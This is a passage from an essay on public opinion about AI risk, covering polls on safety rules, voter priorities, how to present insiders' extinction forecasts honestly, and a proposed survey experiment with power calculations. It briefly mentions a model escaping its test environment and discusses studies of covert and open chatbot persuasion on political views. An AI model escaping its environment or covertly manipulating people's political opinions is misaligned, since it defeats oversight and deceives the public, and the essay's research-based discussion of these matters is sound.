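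| What people chose or supported | Support | Rise if everyone's score goes up by 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 91% | 3 points |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | 4 |
| Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated (Hendrix) | 77% | 6 |
| Safe development matters more than a lead over other countries (Reuters) | 73% | 6 |
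| Stop or slow down, with no condition (Hendrix) | 55% | 8 |
| Pause, because AI is already good enough (Anadolu Agency) | 48% | 8 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 7 |

A change of 0.2 standard deviations is a high estimate, since that was the headlines' effect on perceived danger, and policy views usually change less. With an effect of 0.05, about the same as the climate message's, support for independent standards would rise by only 1 percentage point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

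So a message that doesn't change the 86% figure may still affect opinion. Researchers could test for this by asking about more demanding policies, such as stopping development, or about how strongly people feel. In the Quinnipiac poll, only about half of those concerned about human survival (38% of Americans) were "very" concerned. A message that made somewhat concerned people very concerned would not change the total share who are concerned.

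### Trade-offs

In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China. Many respondents must have wanted both control and innovation, but they didn't have to choose between them, so the ratings don't show which they would give up.

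Questions that force a choice are more useful. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, respondents chose safety over a lead over other countries by 73% to 23%. The Politico poll described progress more favorably, mentioning that advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and respondents preferred a pause by a smaller margin, 48% to 31%. About a fifth chose neither, and both campaigners and their opponents could try to persuade them.

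Even in these questions, pollsters described the downsides of regulation in general terms and didn't ask people to accept a particular loss, such as a cancer treatment arriving two years later. If Amodei is right about AI's medical promise, a slowdown may delay some cures. Support for slowing down would probably fall if pollsters spelled this out. The effect of insider forecasts might then be easier to see, because people who think there is a serious risk of extinction without a slowdown have a much better reason to wait for the treatment than people who don't.

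### Whether people would vote on it

Politicians need to know how many people would change their vote over AI, which depends on how highly voters prioritise the issue as well as on how many support regulation. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organisation started by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores became known through an unsuccessful run for Congress in which he was a top target of the AI industry, so his group had good reason to hope for a higher ranking.

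Britons also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. Three-quarters told YouGov that AI might threaten humanity. Six months later, in June 2026, people most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country, according to the national statistics office (ONS, 2026).

A low ranking doesn't mean that voters are indifferent, since something has to come last. But it does suggest where a warning could make the most difference. Take an invented electorate in which 86% support safety standards and 2% of those supporters would switch candidates over the issue. The share of votes at stake is

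0.86 × 0.02 ≈ 1.7%

If a warning raises support to 90%, the share of all voters who would switch barely rises, reaching 1.8%. If the warning leaves support unchanged but doubles the proportion of supporters who would switch, from 2% to 4%, that share doubles to 3.4%. A poll that measured only support would detect the first change and miss the second, which would matter far more to a candidate in a close race.

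Voters also need a candidate who offers a different approach to AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, which might have helped Democrats, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that they attacked him for resisting regulation. But Labow found that neither party had a clear lead on who would handle AI better. Voters who want safety standards but don't trust either party to deliver them have little reason to change their vote.

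The results of the midterm elections on 3 November can't show how much AI mattered, because voters choose one candidate to represent them on every issue. Bores's defeat is weak evidence for the same reason, and the industry's campaign against him makes it even harder to interpret. Asking voters which issue mattered most to them, in this election and the next, would better measure whether AI is gaining importance.

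Data centres may have influenced more votes than insider forecasts did. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major races. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, and opposition is stronger when the site is in their own community. A data centre is noisy and visible, and a local council may be able to refuse it, whereas a law on testing AI models requires Congress to act. Candidates could therefore benefit from public anger about AI without promising anything that would reduce the dangers Amodei described.

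However, politicians don't always wait for voters. Berkowitz reports that by 13 September, legislators were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. The Reuters/Ipsos poll didn't finish until a week later. The legislators had probably noticed that most of the public already favoured regulation and guessed that the warnings would make the subject harder to ignore. If so, insiders can increase the pressure for a law without changing many people's minds about it.

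## How to tell the public about insider forecasts

Someone who publicises an insider's forecast may want to inform people so that they can judge it for themselves, or to move them towards a particular policy. Informing people means including facts that weaken the case for regulation, which a campaigner who wants a law has a reason to leave out.

A message that informs people well will probably win less immediate support than a one-sided message. But it should earn more trust from sceptics and stay more credible if the predicted date passes and nothing happens.

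### Informing and persuading

*Five rules for evidence communication*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, argues for informing the public. It advises experts to be open about their motives, to report inconvenient findings, and to present benefits and harms in the same way so that people can compare them. It gives a moral reason, that people are entitled to make up their own minds, and a practical one, that audiences want experts to be honest and well-meaning as well as knowledgeable.

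In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared balanced writing with ordinary persuasive writing. They randomly assigned 1,034 British adults to read one of two texts about building a nuclear power plant. One gave the government's arguments for the plant, and the other also covered drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced text 0.17 standard deviations more trustworthy. The difference came from people who had been neutral or negative about nuclear power. In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, readers trusted the two styles about equally on average, but sceptics again trusted the balanced one more.

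However, people who read the persuasive text supported the nuclear plant significantly more than those who read the balanced one, whatever they had thought of nuclear power beforehand. Kerr and his co-authors didn't test a group that read nothing, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. A campaigner who switched from the persuasive text to the balanced one would have gained trust but lost support for the plant.

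That loss is the main argument for persuasion. Trippenbach and colleagues want messages to create "policy demand", meaning enough public pressure to make politicians act. AI companies also advertise their products without saying much about the dangers, so a campaigner who always gives both sides may leave the public with a one-sided view overall. And if a catastrophe could be a few years away, a slow and careful public debate is also risky. But that last argument holds only if the forecast is right, and the audience still has to judge whether it is.

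A subtler objection to informing the public is that honesty about uncertainty can mislead. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that experts should disclose their uncertainties and value judgements, because otherwise they take too much power away from elected politicians. But it takes seriously the philosopher Stephen John's worry that many people have a false idea of how science works. Someone who thinks that real experts are always certain will hear "we don't know exactly" as "we don't know", and anyone who benefits from doubt can exploit this. This seems a better reason to explain uncertainty carefully than to hide it, since opponents of AI regulation will point it out anyway.

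### Quoting only the most alarming insiders

Campaigners who quote only the most frightened insiders risk being accused of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A campaign can deceive the public with accurate quotations if people assume the speakers are typical insiders.

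Suppose that, of 100 researchers at a company, 60 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 30 put it at 5% and 10 put it at 30%. The average is

0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.10 × 30% = 5.1%

A campaign that quoted only the last ten would suggest a figure about six times as high, without misquoting anybody.

Campaigners can reply that a warning sometimes deserves attention even if few experts give it. If one engineer finds a crack in a bridge, it doesn't matter that the others never looked. Experts who stay quiet may also be holding back. RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, argues that worst cases are hard to discuss partly because it is difficult to tell which are plausible and because scientists may be too reticent about them.

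The bridge defence works for insiders who report something they have seen, such as a model escaping its test environment. It works less well for insiders who give a probability of extinction, because their colleagues have usually made their own estimates from much the same evidence. A reasonable rule is that the message should say how the campaign picked its speakers if readers would feel cheated to find out later.

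### Rewriting a vague warning

An invented but typical headline might read "AI insiders warn that superintelligence could wipe us out within years". It doesn't identify the insiders, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability. Here is a version based on Evan Hubinger's forecast:

> Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, a company that sells AI models and has called for AI regulation. In September 2026 he said the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade is more than 10%. This is his personal judgement, as nobody knows how to calculate such a figure reliably. No representative survey shows how many of his colleagues agree. In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered a similar question with no ten-year limit said 5% or less. One proposal is to require independent safety tests before companies release powerful models. Supporters think tests would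 catch dangerous behaviour early, while opponents think they would delay useful products and help China catch up.

Nobody has tested this wording, but there is some evidence behind each part of it.

The first sentence gives readers reason both to listen to Hubinger and to be careful. If he owns shares in Anthropic, the message should mention that too. Some readers will trust him less, but most Americans already distrust AI companies' leaders, and readers would probably lose more trust in him if they learned about the shares from an opponent.

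The second sentence states an event and a deadline because people easily misread a date on its own. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note saying so "to prevent misunderstandings". The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 55% to "later or never", 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that superhuman AI arrives before 2030 is only 45%.

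*AI 2027* is also a story with many details, any of which could turn out wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is valuable even if that future is unlikely. A journalist who quotes such a scenario should therefore describe it as one possible future.

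Some forecasts also need to be presented with their conditions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Leaving out this condition would make the forecast date sound inevitable, and could make people fatalistic about rules that might change it.

Replacing "could" with "more than 10%" follows research on tornado warnings. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to take shelter from 40 simulated storms. Students who saw the chance of a tornado as a percentage understood it best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Those who saw colour codes tended to confuse how likely a tornado was with how severe it would be. Warnings of extinction could easily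 cause the same confusion, because extinction is so severe. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* also reports that people understand warnings better and trust them more when they include probabilities.

The message should also include the forecaster's range, since numerical ranges have reduced trust only slightly in experiments. Hubinger gave no upper figure, so none should be added.

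The sentence about other researchers probably makes the message less alarming, and experiments on scientific dissent suggest that it could reduce support for regulation. But leaving it out would make the message misleading. How much weight readers should give those researchers depends partly on their record, which has been poor recently.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted would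 happen in six months usually took six to 18.

This is a good reason to take insiders' short-term forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe their estimates of extinction risk, which nobody can check for accuracy. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, and most forecasters got that right.

The message ends with something governments could do, because frightening messages tend to work better when they offer a remedy. It also includes opponents' arguments so that it doesn't merely promote the remedy. A campaigner would be tempted to cut those arguments, and judging by the nuclear power experiment, cutting them might raise support.

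### When a forecast fails

People can only ever see a forecast of human extinction fail, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if it came true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) make this point about predictions of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now?*. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 such climate predictions had passed uneventfully. If insiders who warn about AI are wrong, they will build up a similar list of failed predictions.

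Weather researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Gulacsik and her co-authors cite one set of American tornado warnings in which 58% were false alarms, and a study by Simmons and Sutter, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, that linked higher false-alarm rates to more casualties. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People there thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Casualties are a more important outcome than protective action, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, so neither study settles the question.

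Giving a probability seems to help more than slightly reducing false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect how often people followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both.

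A simple calculation shows why a probability protects a forecaster's reputation. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's figure is correct and that there was never any danger. The deadline passes and nothing happens. If the forecaster had said 90%, the listener's trust in the figure should fall from 50% to

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If the forecaster had said 10%, it should fall only to

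0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

A forecast of a 10% chance of doom isn't proven wrong if doom doesn't happen. This is fair to an honest forecaster, but it also means that someone who invents the figure will almost never be caught. Insiders who want people to believe such a figure therefore need to make smaller predictions that could be proven wrong sooner, such as what AI will be able to do next year.

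The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed checks of this kind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the measures they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. Their group has since revised its forecast dates several times.

| Date in 2026 | What the group published |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
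| August | Slightly shorter timelines; progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November | A "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Before the November revision, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues admitted that the speed-up behind this revision surprised them. Even their most aggressive model had given it a probability below 4%. They listed possible reasons the model was wrong and warned that the new post might contain errors because they had written it quickly.

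When forecasters revise their AI forecasts, someone who only sees headlines may think they keep changing their story. We don't know whether revisions reduce trust in AI forecasters, but studies of weather forecasts give some grounds for optimism. In the tornado experiment, each storm came with seven successive forecasts, and percentages remained the best format throughout. In another weather experiment, people trusted forecasts more when successive ones disagreed, perhaps because the disagreement alerted them to the uncertainty. But a storm is over within hours, so people soon learn whether a forecaster is any good, while they may see a dozen revisions to an AI forecast before they see a result.

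Careful forecasts may also reach fewer people. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic climate forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people, so the public was more likely to see the less careful forecasts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the Hubinger message needs a short version that keeps the number.

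### A sentence, an article, a forum or a conversation

A short version might be "An Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%; many other researchers put it lower." This fits in a headline or a social media post and keeps the most important qualification. It is too short to mention Anthropic's interests or a remedy, which an article could easily include.

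In a deliberative forum, a group of randomly chosen citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and debates for several days. The citizens could ask Hubinger why he still works at Anthropic, or ask a sceptic what evidence would change the sceptic's mind. This is probably the best format for informing people, but it reaches perhaps a hundred at a time. It is useful because it shows politicians what people want once they understand the subject. Learning more won't necessarily make participants hopeful, as the British group that studied net zero showed.

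A chatbot can also answer questions, and it can reach far more people than a forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income had an effect of 21 points, compared with 1 point for the covert version, which suggests that format matters a lot.

The comparison exaggerates the importance of format, because 40% of the people given the covert chatbot never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences that named the policy typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the open conversation also answered the questions immediately afterwards, so they had read the arguments more recently.

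Other experiments suggest that content matters more than conversation. Argyle (2025) did not find that interacting with an AI was much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and concluded that AI outdid skilled human persuaders by rapidly supplying more information. After coaching, the humans could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A good article might therefore achieve much of what a chatbot does, if people read it to the end.

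Few people would choose to have such a conversation. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting. If one adult in 200 talked to a chatbot about AI risk and each conversation had the full 21-point effect, national opinion would move by

0.005 × 21 ≈ 0.1 percentage points

A headline that reached half the country and moved its readers by a single point would achieve five times as much.

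The 21 points also measure persuasion rather than understanding. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, and it moved supporters of a basic income (0.42 standard deviations) more than opponents (0.22). The same technique could presumably turn people against AI safety rules, and most Americans would be potential targets because they support such rules.

The chatbot's maker also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's models were the most persuasive. Using an Anthropic model to explain an Anthropic researcher's forecast would create an obvious conflict of interest. People may also dislike being targeted by a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch,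 2026) found that people in the United States and Britain judged political outreach more negatively when it aimed to persuade and when it used AI.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would answer the main question directly. It would randomly vary three features of a short forecast.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source | A researcher at an AI company, a university researcher, or nobody named |
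| Date | Near (such as 2028) or far (such as 2050) |
| Proposed response | Independent safety tests and how they would work, or none |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 texts. A control group would read an unrelated text of the same length. Varying all three features at once is efficient because every reader helps answer each question. For example, researchers could compare everyone who read a near date with everyone who read a far one, whatever the source.

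The texts should report real forecasts. University researchers with short timelines are easy to find. Insiders who expect powerful AI only around 2050 presumably exist, but they seldom make the news, so the experimenters might have to interview some. Otherwise, they would have to invent a forecast and tell participants afterwards that it was made up.

Participants would then answer questions about five outcomes:

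- belief: how likely they think it is that AI will reach the stated ability by the near date
- worry: how worried they are about it
- hopelessness: whether anything governments do now could still change the outcome
- policy support: whether they favour specific rules, and whether they think those rules would come in time
- priority: whether they would choose a candidate who supports the rules over one they prefer on another issue

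The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as the difference in support for a rule between people who read an insider's forecast and a control group. They should choose a rule that about 50% of people already support, such as an unconditional slowdown. If 86% already supported the rule, a 3-point rise would require roughly twice as large a shift in underlying opinion as it would at 50%.

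To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53%, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350 people.

Three sources and a control group make four groups, so the study would need about 17,400 people, roughly seven times as many as Menon and Zhang surveyed. Nearly 1,100 people would read each of the 12 texts. The comparison between near and far dates would be slightly more precise, because about 6,500 people would read each. If the researchers treated four comparisons as equally important and corrected for the added risk of a false positive, they would need about 24,700 people.

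Even 17,400 people would be too few to answer some questions, such as whether proposing a remedy matters more when the date is near. Researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error, and could reliably detect a gap between them only if it were about 5 points or more.

Asking people about the policy before the experiment would save money by reducing the number of participants needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by about 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, each group would need only about 2,200 people and the whole experiment about 8,900. The researchers should ask the first question at least a week before the experiment, because people who have just given an answer may repeat it to stay consistent.

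The follow-up, perhaps four weeks later, would be the hardest part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla kept 81% of their participants until the final survey, but they paid people to take part every week. If 80% of the original 4,350 in each group came back, the researchers could reliably detect an effect of 3.4 points. The effect will probably be smaller by then. In a side experiment by Velez and his co-authors, a chatbot gave people a positive view of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. At that rate, a 3-point effect would shrink to 1.8 points. Without the earlier answers to adjust for, the follow-up would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small, and an 80% chance would require about 12,100 returning participants per group.
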